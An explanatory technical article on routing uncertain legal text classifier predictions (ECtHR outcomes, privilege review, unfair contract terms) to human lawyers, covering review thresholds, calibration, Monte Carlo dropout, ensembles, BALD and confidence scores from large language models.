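# Using classifier uncertainty to send legal text predictions to human review, and where it fails

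## Legal text classifiers, their scores and the review rule

A legal text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of labels and gives each label a score. For example, it may label the facts of a court case "violation", an email "privileged" or a contract clause "unfair". These models make mistakes, so a common safeguard is to accept predictions made with high confidence and have a lawyer check the rest. Machine-learning researchers call this selective classification, selective prediction or classification with a reject option. It directs lawyers' time to the texts the model most likely got wrong. It fails when the model makes an error with high confidence, because no lawyer checks that prediction.

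### Three tasks and the price of a wrong label

Case outcome classification means labelling a court case with its outcome from a text of its facts. Much of the research uses the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The standard data come from *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of seven English-language legal datasets. Its ECtHR part holds about 11,000 cases, split by date into 9,000 for training (2001 to 2016), 1,000 for tuning (2016 and 2017) and 1,000 for testing (2017 to 2019). A model therefore has to classify later cases than those it learned from, as it would in use. In Task A the model names the Convention articles that the court found violated, and in Task B those that the applicant alleged were violated. The benchmark keeps 10 of the Convention's 66 articles and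 drops those that a state cannot breach, that rarely come up or that concern procedure.

Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) used the same cases in *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, which they describe as the first systematic study of selective prediction in legal language processing. They used 14 articles and added a variant in which the model also sees the allegations. They call the task classification rather than forecasting because the court often finalises the fact text only once the outcome is known. Five of the 14 articles have a base rate, the share of cases that carry the label, below 1% in the training data. For those articles, a model that always answers "no violation" is useless even though it is right more than 99% of the time.

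Neither study estimates how much harm a wrong label would do, and Santosh and colleagues say they do not advocate using such models in courts. The harm depends on how the labels are used. If a legal-aid group used them to decide which complaints a lawyer reads, a missed violation could leave a good complaint unread, and nobody would have a reason to reopen it, while a false "violation" would take the lawyer an hour to read. For a political scientist counting violations by article, the two errors would be about equally bad.

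In American civil suits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A document that meets the request is responsive, and the party holding it must hand it over unless it is privileged, as confidential communication between lawyer and client often is. Privileged documents go on a log that the other side can see and contest. For *Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege*, Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur (2018) asked two lawyers and a technical expert, all senior in the field, to put a dollar cost on each possible error in a case they knew. They put the cost of handing over a responsive document that was privileged at $600, $100 and $1,000, and the cost of logging as privileged a document that should have been handed over at $150, $10 and $1. Wrongful disclosure was therefore 4, 10 and 1,000 times as expensive as needless withholding. A document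 wrongly placed on the log can still be released after a challenge, but disclosure can't be undone once the opponent has read the document.

That ordering can reverse, so someone has to estimate the two costs for each case. Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani give an example in *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?* If each disclosed privileged document carries a 2% chance of a $100,000 settlement, it costs $2,000 on average. If lawyers also expect that about 20 wrongly withheld documents would provoke a challenge and force the same settlement, each wrongly withheld document costs $5,000.

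All three of the 2018 experts also priced human review, at $1 per document for responsiveness and $5 for privilege. Hourly rates vary far more. *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) cites up to $1,000 for the senior attorneys who sometimes label training documents and perhaps $40 for the contract attorneys who often do most of the review. It also cites a model agreement of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division under which the classifier's responsiveness decisions stand without any human check once training is over.

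Contract checking is the third task. LexGLUE includes 9,414 sentences from the terms of service of 50 online platforms, which annotators marked for eight types of unfair term under EU consumer law. One of the sentences lets Tinder close an account without notice if it believes the user broke the agreement. A second collection has 80,000 provisions from contracts filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sorted into 100 topics. Chalkidis and colleagues don't estimate how much harm errors do in either collection, but missing a term is clearly worse than flagging one by mistake. If a consumer group misses an unfair term, it stays in place for every user of the platform, whereas a false alarm only means reading one more sentence. Similarly, a company buying another might overlook a change-of-control clause that the classifier filed under "Assignments", while the reverse mistake only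 gives someone an extra clause to read.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. Hugging Face's *LexGLUE* page lists 2021 results as F1 scores out of 100, which are lowered by both missed and false labels. The best models scored 73.8 on ECtHR Task A, 80.4 on Task B and 96.0 on unfair terms.

### From text to score to rule

A classifier first turns the text into numbers. Older systems count words and give rare ones more weight. Newer ones use a transformer, a neural network that has already learned from a large body of text. ECtHR fact texts are long, so Santosh and colleagues encode each paragraph separately, pass the results through a further layer that relates the paragraphs to one another, and pool everything into one list of numbers for the case. A last layer combines that list into a raw score $z$ for each label, which can be any number, positive or negative. The logistic function then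 squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes about 0.88, and −3 becomes about 0.05. When exactly one of several labels must apply, a related function called softmax makes the scores add up to 1. Neither function guarantees that 88% of the texts with a score of 0.88 carry the label.

For a yes-or-no label, confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. A score of 0.05 for "violation" is thus a prediction of "no violation" with confidence 0.95. Write $f(x)$ for the predicted label of text $x$, $c(x)$ for the confidence and $\gamma$ for a threshold. The review rule is:

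$$\text{result}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } c(x) > \gamma \\ \text{send to a human} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\gamma = 0.8$, every prediction with a score from 0.2 to 0.8 goes to a lawyer. This range is the review band, and a prediction inside it is a flagged prediction. A prediction that stands without human review is an automated prediction. In the ECtHR tasks, each article has its own score and can have its own threshold, so the same case may have an automated prediction on the right to a fair trial and a flagged one on the ban on torture. Andersen and Maalej (2022) apply the same rule to film reviews, news topics and hateful comments in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*. Both they and Oard and colleagues (2018) make the simplification of treating the human's answer as correct by definition.

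C. K. Chow described the rule in 1957, long before the networks existed, for machines that read printed characters. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the general relation between the errors a system makes and the cases it rejects. When the true probabilities are known, the best threshold follows from how bad an error is relative to a rejection.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the field much of its present vocabulary. They treated the system as a pair, a classifier plus a function that decides when to accept its answer. They showed that such a pair can avoid errors altogether under two strong assumptions, that the labels follow a fixed rule without noise and that this rule is among a finite list of candidates. The system then answers only where all candidates that fit the training data agree,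 and the share of texts it has to refuse shrinks as the training data grow. With infinitely many candidates the guarantee can fail. Even for simple linear classifiers, there are some distributions of data on which the system is certain to avoid errors only if it refuses every text. They also note that the optimal rule in their setting does not come from putting a threshold on a score, which they call "the commonly used heuristic". Legal review schemes use this paper's vocabulary together with the threshold heuristic, but the guarantee does not cover them, because judges disagree and facts are ambiguous, so the labels are not free of noise.

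### Counting what the rule catches

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions and 80 are wrong. The rule flags 200 of the predictions, including 56 of the wrong ones. The other 800 are automated, so coverage, the share of all predictions that are automated, is 80%. The 24 wrong predictions among those 800 are the escaped errors.

Selective risk is the share of automated predictions that are wrong, here 24 out of 800, or 3%. The escaped-error rate is those 24 errors as a share of all 1,000 cases, or 2.4%. The caught-error share is the share of the classifier's errors that fell inside the review band, here 56 out of 80, or 70%. The escaped-error rate equals selective risk times coverage (0.03 × 0.80). It also equals the original error rate times the share of errors not caught (0.08 × 0.30).

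For comparison, 200 predictions picked at random would contain about 16 errors. By reading the 200 flagged predictions instead, the lawyer can find three and a half times as many errors, though 144 of the flagged predictions were correct. If the lawyer corrects every error in the band, overall accuracy rises from 92% to 97.6%.

Quoting only one of these figures can easily mislead readers. The table compares the example with two invented variants, one with a wider review band and one with a better classifier.

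| | Example | Wider band | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions in 1,000 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged predictions | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Errors among them | 56 | 68 | 20 |
| Coverage | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Selective risk | 3% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Escaped-error rate | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2% |
| Caught-error share | 70% | 85% | 50% |

Widening the band doubles the lawyer's work, but reviewing the additional 200 texts catches only 12 more errors. The better classifier has the lowest caught-error share of the three, yet fewer of its errors go uncaught than of the original's. A low caught-error share can therefore accompany a good result, and a classifier that makes many errors can have a high share and still give a poor result.

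*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) interprets selective risk as the chance of a "silent" failure in a prediction that the system has accepted. This is the right figure for a client who asks about one particular document that no lawyer read, but a firm answerable for the whole collection would want the escaped-error rate. Neither figure separates privileged documents handed to the opponent from documents wrongly logged as privileged. At the first expert's prices, 24 escaped errors cost $14,400 if all are of the first kind and $3,600 if all are of the second.

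### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score should rank predictions well and be calibrated, but it can do one without the other. Good ranking means that wrong predictions get lower confidence than right ones. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the predictions given a confidence of 0.8 are right.

If each of the 1,000 predictions above had a confidence of 0.92, the score would be perfectly calibrated, since 92% of them are right, but it would not help in choosing which 200 to review. Now suppose a well-calibrated score does rank the predictions, and every confidence is moved halfway to 1, so that 0.6 becomes 0.8 and 0.9 becomes 0.95. The order does not change, so the 200 least confident predictions are still the same ones, with the same 56 errors. But the confidences are now too high, and a lawyer who had fixed the review threshold at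 0.8 would receive far fewer texts than before.

Real classifiers often look like this second case. Andersen and Maalej trained a small transformer to detect hateful comments, and it was right about 94% of the time. Its confidence averaged 98.5% on right answers and 86.6% on wrong ones. It ranked predictions well, giving the right one higher confidence in roughly nine of ten pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. But its confidence was too high overall. Weighted by how often the classifier was right and wrong, the two averages give an overall confidence of about 97.8%, which implies 22 errors per 1,000 comments when there were about 60.

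Santosh and colleagues measure how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. One of their metrics, refinement, pairs each correct prediction with each wrong one and gives the share of pairs in which the wrong one has the higher confidence, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. They often describe their results as better or worse "calibration", but their findings are best read as findings about ranking, because the three metrics they use to compare models would not change if every confidence moved halfway to 1.

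Confidence scores need only rank predictions correctly when the review rule depends only on their order. A firm that can afford to review 200 documents takes the 200 with the lowest confidence. Ranking is also enough for ordering a review queue, or for trying several thresholds on a sample of labelled cases and keeping one with acceptable selective risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes rules that minimise cost, rules that meet a risk target and rules that meet a coverage target. *On discriminative learning of prediction uncertainty* shows theoretically that a score that orders cases by their true risk is enough to build an optimal rejection rule. The firm must still choose a cutoff, which requires labelled cases if the scores aren't calibrated.

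Calibration is necessary when people use the number itself in a calculation or judgement. A lawyer who reads "82% likely privileged" will take it at face value. A manager who adds up the stated chances of error to forecast how many mistakes remain in the unreviewed pile needs those chances to be right. So does anyone who computes a threshold from costs instead of finding it on labelled cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors.

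Very small errors in a stated probability can lead to the wrong review decision. If a classifier gives a responsive document a 1% chance of being privileged, and disclosing it by mistake costs $600, the first expert's figure, then the expected cost of producing it unread is $6. A $5 privilege check is therefore worth the money, even though the classifier is 99% confident that the document is not privileged. If the true chance is 0.5%, the expected cost is $3 and the check is not worth the money.

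## Estimating uncertainty with Bayesian and dropout methods

The simplest confidence score is the highest class probability, which served as $c(x)$ in the review rule above. Researchers also call it softmax response, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists it as a traditional baseline for selective prediction. It requires no extra computation because the classifier already produces it.

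The classifier's score is limited because it comes from a single network. Training settles on one set of parameters, the millions of numbers that determine how the network turns a text into a score, although many other sets would fit the training texts about equally well. These alternatives mostly give similar scores on familiar texts but can give very different ones on an unusual text, and a single network's score doesn't reflect that disagreement. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates the problem with two classes. The raw score continues its trend beyond the last training example, so a point far from all the training data gets a probability of 1. Similarly, if words like "counsel" and "advice" raise a privilege classifier's score for an email, a legal newsletter full of them could score 0.999 even though the training set contained no newsletters.

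### Averaging over many networks

A Bayesian method keeps many sets of parameters and weights each by how plausible it is, given the training data and whatever one assumed beforehand (the prior). The prediction is the weighted average:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Here $x$ is the text, $y$ the label, $\theta$ a set of parameters and $D$ the training data. Suppose there were only three candidate parameter sets, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their scores for "violation" in a case were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted average is 0.73, whereas a network using only the most plausible set would output 0.9.

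Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with 110 million parameters, the size of the standard language model BERT, so practical methods approximate it. The most popular shortcut is Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced. Dropout itself is an older training technique: at each training step, the software switches off a random selection of the network's units, so that the network doesn't come to depend on a few of them. Normally all units are back on when the network makes predictions. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout is mathematically equivalent to an approximate form of Bayesian inference, and that leaving it on afterwards gives a usable estimate of uncertainty. The procedure has four steps:

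1. Train the network with dropout as usual.
2. Run a new text through it with a random selection of units switched off, and record the score.
3. Repeat this $T$ times, with a fresh random selection each time.
4. Use the average of the $T$ scores as the prediction and their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

The method works on any network already trained with dropout. It needs $T$ passes per text instead of one, though they can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for some of their plots and found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

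"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" demonstrates dropout uncertainty on a handwritten 1 rotated step by step through 12 images, with 100 passes per image. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. On the two images classified as 5, a single pass could give that digit a high score, but the scores from different passes covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The paper suggests that a system should ask a person to label such an image, and gives the example of a post office sorting letters by zip code.

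Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Uncertainty in Document Classification*, built this into a review scheme for text. They ran each document through the network 100 times, counted how often each label won, and treated a split vote as uncertainty. On 20,000 newsgroup posts in 20 topics, setting aside the most uncertain 30% raised accuracy from 78% to 92%. By the paper's evaluation method, the 92% is the accuracy on the remaining posts, though the abstract presents it as the result of handing the uncertain posts to human experts. This is a selective risk of about 8% at 70% coverage. If the experts labelled every post they received correctly, as the study assumes, overall accuracy would be about 94%.

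Two details of that study matter for legal use. First, the 2019 results come mainly from a small convolutional network. When Zhang and colleagues tried BERT, setting aside 30% of posts improved accuracy by only 6%, against 14% for the small network. BERT was more accurate when few posts were set aside, but the small network overtook it as the share grew. Second, vote counting ignores the score behind each vote, so in a yes-or-no task, a document that scores 0.55 on every pass gets a unanimous vote and looks certain.

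The spread of the scores depends partly on the dropout rate, the chance that a unit is switched off. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives this dependence as the main reason dropout estimates are less well calibrated than those of ensembles. The dependence isn't always strong. On a small regression task, Gal and Ghahramani found almost no difference between rates of 0.1 and 0.2 by the end of training. Still, a firm that uses the spread to decide what lawyers read should try several rates on labelled cases.

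An ensemble averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five networks as a default. They train each network on all the data, but with different random starting parameters and the examples in a different order. Training each network on its own random resample of the data made results worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. In their tests, ensembles matched or clearly beat Monte Carlo dropout.

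They also explain why an ensemble could do better than even exact Bayesian averaging. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true, and with more data it puts more and more weight on the best one. An ensemble keeps combining its members, which helps when none of them is true. However, it requires training and storing five models. Most legal classifiers also start from a pretrained transformer, and if all five networks start from the same one, they may well share its mistakes.

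### Disagreement between passes

Averaging a dropout network's scores across passes hides how much they vary, which can matter. Suppose the network scores three documents for "privileged". Document A scores 0.50 on every pass, B alternates between 0.05 and 0.95, and C scores 0.97 on every pass. A and B have the same mean, 0.50, but A's score never changes while B's swings widely between passes.

The usual way to measure this difference is mutual information, which builds on entropy. For a yes-or-no label with probability $p$, entropy in bits is:

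$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 1 at $p=0.5$ and falls to 0 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Mutual information is the entropy of the average score minus the average entropy of the single scores:

$$I = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h(p_t)$$

For B, the average score of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, while each single score, 0.05 or 0.95, has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, so the difference is about 0.71 bits. For A, both entropies are 1 bit, so the difference is 0.

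| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on successive passes | 0.50, 0.50, … | 0.05, 0.95, … | 0.97, 0.97, … |
| Mean score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Entropy of the mean (bits) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Average entropy of single passes (bits) | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

The three entropy rows correspond to standard terms, which *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) sets out. The entropy of the mean is total uncertainty. The average entropy of the passes estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the case itself and would remain even with more training data. Mutual information estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much knowing the right parameters would reduce uncertainty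 about the label. For B, knowing them would cut the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.29 bits.

This measure is also called BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, developed it to choose which examples people should label for training. For that purpose it makes sense to pick B rather than A, because a label for B would help decide between versions of the model that contradict each other, while one for A might just record a random outcome.

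The purpose of review is to catch errors. If the scores are calibrated, the classifier is wrong about half the time on documents like A and on documents like B, so a lawyer should see both. A rule based on the mean score flags both, but a rule based on mutual information alone misses A. The mean score or total entropy is therefore a safer basis for choosing what to review. Mutual information is more useful after flagging, for deciding whether it is worth labelling more documents of the same kind.

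None of these measures flags C, because its confidence is high and the passes agree. That is fine if C is privileged, but it could be a routine invoice from a law firm. If the training set happened to contain invoices only inside privileged bundles, the network would have learned that invoices are privileged, and switching off a random tenth of its units may not change that prediction. The passes all rely on what the network learned in one training run, so they can all repeat the same mistakes.

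*SECURE-AI* (2026) documents errors of this kind in software that detects coughs in sound recordings. Over 20 dropout passes, wrong predictions had lower average entropy than right ones (0.451 against 0.571), so keeping only the least uncertain half of the predictions reduced accuracy, by 17.8 percentage points on one dataset. Many of the errors were false alarms on which every pass agreed. Dropout can therefore do worse than choosing cases for review at random, although one audio task can't show how common this is with legal texts.

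### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less clean than the table suggests. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), the aleatoric reading is exact only if each model is perfectly calibrated. The classifier may score Document A at 0.50 because it mixes legal and business advice so evenly that lawyers would disagree about it. Or the document may be in a language the classifier never learned, in which case the uncertainty is epistemic even though mutual information is still 0.

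*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites related criticisms that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty become nearly random when the data are ambiguous. Legal data are often ambiguous. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a benchmark in which estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty had a rank correlation of at least 0.88 on a standard set of images. It also reports that the epistemic estimate's correlation with the true aleatoric uncertainty, which it is not supposed to measure, was 0.985 in a pretrained network and 0.312 in one trained from scratch. This comparison is relevant to legal classifiers because most of them start from pretrained models.

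Kirsch found that disagreement also shrinks as models grow, which he calls epistemic uncertainty collapse. He divided 24 image classifiers into groups, averaged the predictions within each group and measured the disagreement between groups. Larger groups disagreed less, even on kinds of images that none of the classifiers had trained on. He hypothesizes that a large network averages over many internal sub-networks in the same way. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cites a separate study by Fellaji and Pennerath, in which estimates of epistemic uncertainty became small in larger models even when training data were scarce.

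Mutual information can shrink as a model grows and still rank inputs well by uncertainty. When Kirsch widened small networks that read handwritten digits, mutual information fell but became slightly better at identifying out-of-distribution images. The shrinkage would be a bigger problem for a review scheme with a fixed cutoff. If a firm flags every prediction above 0.2 bits and then switches to a larger model, hardly any predictions may reach a lawyer, even if the larger model makes no fewer mistakes.

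### BayesJudge

*BayesJudge* (Azam, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) adapts Monte Carlo dropout to legal texts, with two changes to the standard method, to identify uncertain predictions for human review.

The first is a kernel, a function that transforms the network's inputs so that a simple model can capture more complicated relations. They chose a squared kernel, which lets the model consider pairs of features together. For example, detention and the absence of a lawyer might mean more in combination than separately. The other kernels they tried gave results about 5% lower.

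The second is a prior on the dropout rates. Each layer's rate gets a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters that act like counts of imaginary earlier successes and failures. Azam and colleagues set both to 0.0001. Counts this close to zero add almost no existing knowledge to the model, which is the purpose for which they recommend priors. They chose the values by experiment, after finding that 0.1 lowered the F1 score by 10%. Their formula for updating the prior is also hard to interpret, because it adds up the input texts instead of the successes, as the textbook version does.

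The BayesJudge paper tested the method with four pretrained models on two yes-or-no tasks. The first was deciding whether an ECtHR case involved a violation of any article, with 7,100 training cases and 2,998 test cases. The second was deciding whether a sentence overrules an earlier decision, with 2,400 sentences in all. The baseline already used a version of Monte Carlo dropout, so the results show the effect of adding the kernel and prior, not the benefit of dropout over plain probabilities. The table gives the ECtHR results as Brier scores, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, where lower is better. Each cell shows the baseline score first, then the BayesJudge score. "5-shot" and "15-shot" mean training on a handful of labelled examples.

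| Pretrained model | 5-shot | 15-shot | Full training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.288 → 0.272 | 0.250 → 0.236 | 0.138 → 0.137 |
| Custom Legal-BERT | 0.287 → 0.242 | 0.301 → 0.245 | 0.149 → 0.145 |
| Legal-BERT | 0.232 → 0.218 | 0.215 → 0.200 | 0.140 → 0.139 |
| Legal-RoBERTa | 0.252 → 0.236 | 0.240 → 0.237 | 0.128 → 0.127 |

With few training examples, BayesJudge improves the scores, but from a very poor starting point. In both few-shot settings, Legal-RoBERTa with BayesJudge scores the same as a model that gives every case the same label, and it is right 65.8% of the time. A model that ignored the text and gave every case a 65.8% chance of the more common label would have a Brier score of about 0.225, and only Legal-BERT does better than that. With the full training data the gains nearly vanish, and Azam and colleagues report no margins of error, so a difference of 0.001 may be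 noise. The method helps somewhat more on the overruling task, where full training data brought Legal-RoBERTa's score down from 0.104 to 0.047 and BERT's from 0.040 to 0.032.

Azam and colleagues treat predictions with scores from 0.45 to 0.55 as borderline cases for review. Their chart for one model after 15-shot training shows that scores near 0 and 1 are mostly right and scores near the middle are often wrong. They don't report how many predictions fall in the band or what share of the errors it catches, so nobody can judge the scheme. With full training data, BERT with BayesJudge was right on 84.2% of the ECtHR test cases, so it made about 470 errors, and the band might contain 200 of them or 20. The band is also so narrow that it would suit only a firm for which checking a text costs nearly half as much as a wrong label.

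The number may be low. Azam and colleagues concede that BayesJudge tends to become overconfident as the amount of data grows, even when its predictions are wrong. An overconfident classifier gives few scores near 0.5, so as a firm collected more training cases, fewer predictions would fall in the band and more of the remaining errors would look like document C.

### Rewriting uncertain texts

Azam and colleagues also propose an automated substitute for the lawyer. They took the passages with uncertain predictions and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them in more legal language, using one prompt that improved the vocabulary and another that also lengthened the sentences. Then they ran the new versions through the same classifier. Accuracy on these passages rose by 20% with the first prompt and 27% with the second.

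The example comes from the overruling task. In the original sentence, a state argues that there is no evidence of an improper police interrogation, and that a suspect's second statement was therefore admissible. The sentence overrules nothing, but the classifier labelled it as overruling. The first rewrite changed "argues" to "contends" and "no evidence" to "an absence of evidence demonstrating", and the classifier labelled it correctly. The longer rewrite adds that the statement should be admissible "in accordance with established legal principles".

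In this procedure, nobody looks up the decision or reads the surrounding pages, and ChatGPT receives no facts that the classifier lacked. Azam and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra legal terms, which bring the text closer to what the classifier saw in pretraining. This explanation is reasonable, since unfamiliar wording may be a real obstacle that a faithful rewrite removes, much as a translation would. But it also means that the label depends on style, which matters a great deal when the wording is itself the evidence. Rewriting an employee's casual email to sound like legal correspondence could push the classifier towards "privileged", and rewriting a contract clause replaces the wording that the parties signed.

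Azam and colleagues also don't compare their accuracy figures with what they would get by reversing every label in the uncertain range. This comparison matters because they observe that predictions in that range tend to be wrong. If only 40% were right, reversing them all would bring accuracy to 60% without ChatGPT. It would also help to know how many confident, correct predictions become wrong after the same rewriting. Until someone has checked this, it is safer to use rewriting as an additional warning and send a text to a lawyer if its label changes with the wording.

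### Comparing the methods on human rights cases

Santosh and colleagues tested whether dropout improves on plain probabilities in legal work, using the ECtHR tasks described earlier. They combined five pretrained models, four confidence estimators and four training losses (the quantities that training tries to minimise), for 80 configurations on each of three tasks. One estimator was the highest class probability. The other three were the mean probability, the variance of the probabilities and BALD, all computed with Monte Carlo dropout.

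All three dropout estimators ranked correct predictions above wrong ones better than the plain probability did, on every task and metric and for both rare and common articles. The differences among the three were small, with BALD very slightly ahead. Santosh and colleagues note that an earlier study by Xin and colleagues found the opposite. Dropout also takes a lot of computation here, because ECtHR fact texts are long and every extra pass has to process the text again. Santosh and colleagues' metrics summarise performance over all possible thresholds, so they don't show how many more errors a lawyer would catch by reviewing, say, 20% of the predictions.

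BALD is usually taken to measure only epistemic uncertainty, but Santosh and colleagues suggest that it did best because it measures total uncertainty, while the mean probability and the variance reflect only the epistemic part. Documents A and B show why the usual reading is right. The mean probability treats them alike, whereas BALD and the variance both give A a value of zero. The study's formula for BALD adds the two entropy terms where the standard one subtracts, possibly a misprint. As printed, the formula would rate A as the least certain of the three documents, which does resemble total uncertainty. Since BALD did only marginally better, a practitioner loses little by using the mean probability, which is easier to explain.

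The choice of pretrained model also affected how well a classifier ranked its errors. General-purpose BERT ranked them worst. Among the legal models of the same size, InCaseLawBERT ranked them best, although it was less accurate than BERT. It was pretrained on Indian and American court documents and no ECtHR text. Among these legal models, those pretrained on more ECtHR text ranked their errors worse, perhaps because they had picked up misleading patterns from that court's documents. Santosh and colleagues could not test this explanation because they lacked the computing power to pretrain models that differed only in their exposure to ECtHR text.

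Larger models did not reliably improve uncertainty estimates. The large version of LexLM, a model pretrained on texts from several legal systems, had the best ranking on the easiest task, identifying the articles applicants allege were violated. It lost this advantage on the two harder tasks, which concern the violations the court found. On those tasks it was more accurate than the base version but became overconfident.

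The most useful change to training was a penalty on confident errors, which compares pairs of cases within each training batch. If the model is more confident about the case it does worse on, the penalty adds the square of the confidence gap to the loss. For example, with a confidence of 0.95 on a wrong answer and 0.70 on a right one, the penalty is 0.25², or 0.0625. This improved the ranking on all three tasks without harming accuracy. It worked less well for rarely violated articles, probably because few batches contain enough violations to compare. A loss that directly targeted expected calibration error made both the ranking and the accuracy worse. Of these methods, only the pairwise penalty works on errors like document C during training, and it can only correct those that appear in the training set.

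### Work since 2024

More recent research has partly moved away from dropout. A law firm that accesses a commercial language model through the developer's service cannot switch off units inside it, so it must estimate uncertainty another way. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read ECtHR cases, score each paragraph of the facts, and say whether the court found any violation. Instead of dropout, Saka used a conformal layer, which sets its thresholds using labelled cases, to decide what to send to a human.

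Saka also tried a different Bayesian calculation, which combines facts instead of models. It starts from the base rate of violations, 89.8%, and multiplies in the evidence from each paragraph as if the paragraphs were independent. In one case, about a father whose paternity claim the domestic courts had rejected as too late, Claude scored the nine paragraphs between 0.56 and 0.97. The scores averaged 0.79, but the Bayesian calculation gave 0.12. The court found a violation. Because the base rate is so high, any paragraph scoring below 0.898 counts as evidence against a violation, and multiplication compounds the effect. When a word-frequency classifier scored the paragraphs, the same calculation gave 96% of cases a violation probability of 0.000, although about nine in ten were violations. A review band around 0.5 would have flagged almost none of them.

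On a balanced sample of 200 cases, using the language models' own probabilities with the conformal layer sent about 68% of the errors to review and automated 51% of cases with Claude and 59% with GPT-5.5. A version that combined the paragraph scores more cautiously caught about 87% of the errors but automated only about 21% of cases. Saka's headline result is better, with 96.3% of errors caught and 96.8% of automated predictions correct. But it comes from the full set of 1,000 test cases, and the language models scored only 200 of them, so it relies on the word-frequency classifier. That system also automated just 14% of cases, and sending a random 86% of cases to lawyers would have caught about 86% of the errors.

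## Confidence scores from large language models

A large language model can classify documents without any training on the task. The user puts descriptions of the labels and the document in a prompt, and the model writes a label such as "privileged". That answer doesn't include a confidence score, so the user has to get one another way. The four main options are the probability the model assigned to the label's wording, a confidence number the model writes when prompted for one, agreement among repeated answers, and the output of a second model trained to predict errors.

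A model's confidence scores can differ widely for the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. They also found no calibration results in the developers' reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A firm therefore has to test its chosen score on its own documents.

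### Where each score comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If a label is several tokens long, its score is the product of their probabilities, rescaled so that the scores of all labels add up to 1:

$$p(\ell \mid x)=\frac{s(\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} s(\ell')},\qquad s(\ell)=\prod_{j} P(t_j \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

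Here $x$ is the prompt and $t_j$ is the $j$-th token of label $\ell$. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.27 to "privileged" as the first word, 0.63 to "not", and the rest to other words. After "not", it assigns 0.98 to "privileged" as the next word. The label "not privileged" then has a probability of 0.63 × 0.98, or about 0.62, which becomes 0.70 after rescaling.

Confidence scores based on token probabilities require access to those probabilities. Anyone running an open model has them, but commercial services vary in what they provide. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, got no usable probabilities from OpenAI's o3 or from DeepSeek. For GPT-4o they got only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, so they had to give any answer option outside the top five a probability of 0.

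A user can get a stated confidence from any chatbot by asking for a number. These numbers tend to be round. When Michael and colleagues asked models to predict people's lifespans, 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a variant of this method, the user shows the answer to a model in a second call and asks how likely it is to be correct. Developers can also train a model to state its confidence better. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports fewer overconfident errors after such training, but a firm can only do this if it can retrain the model.

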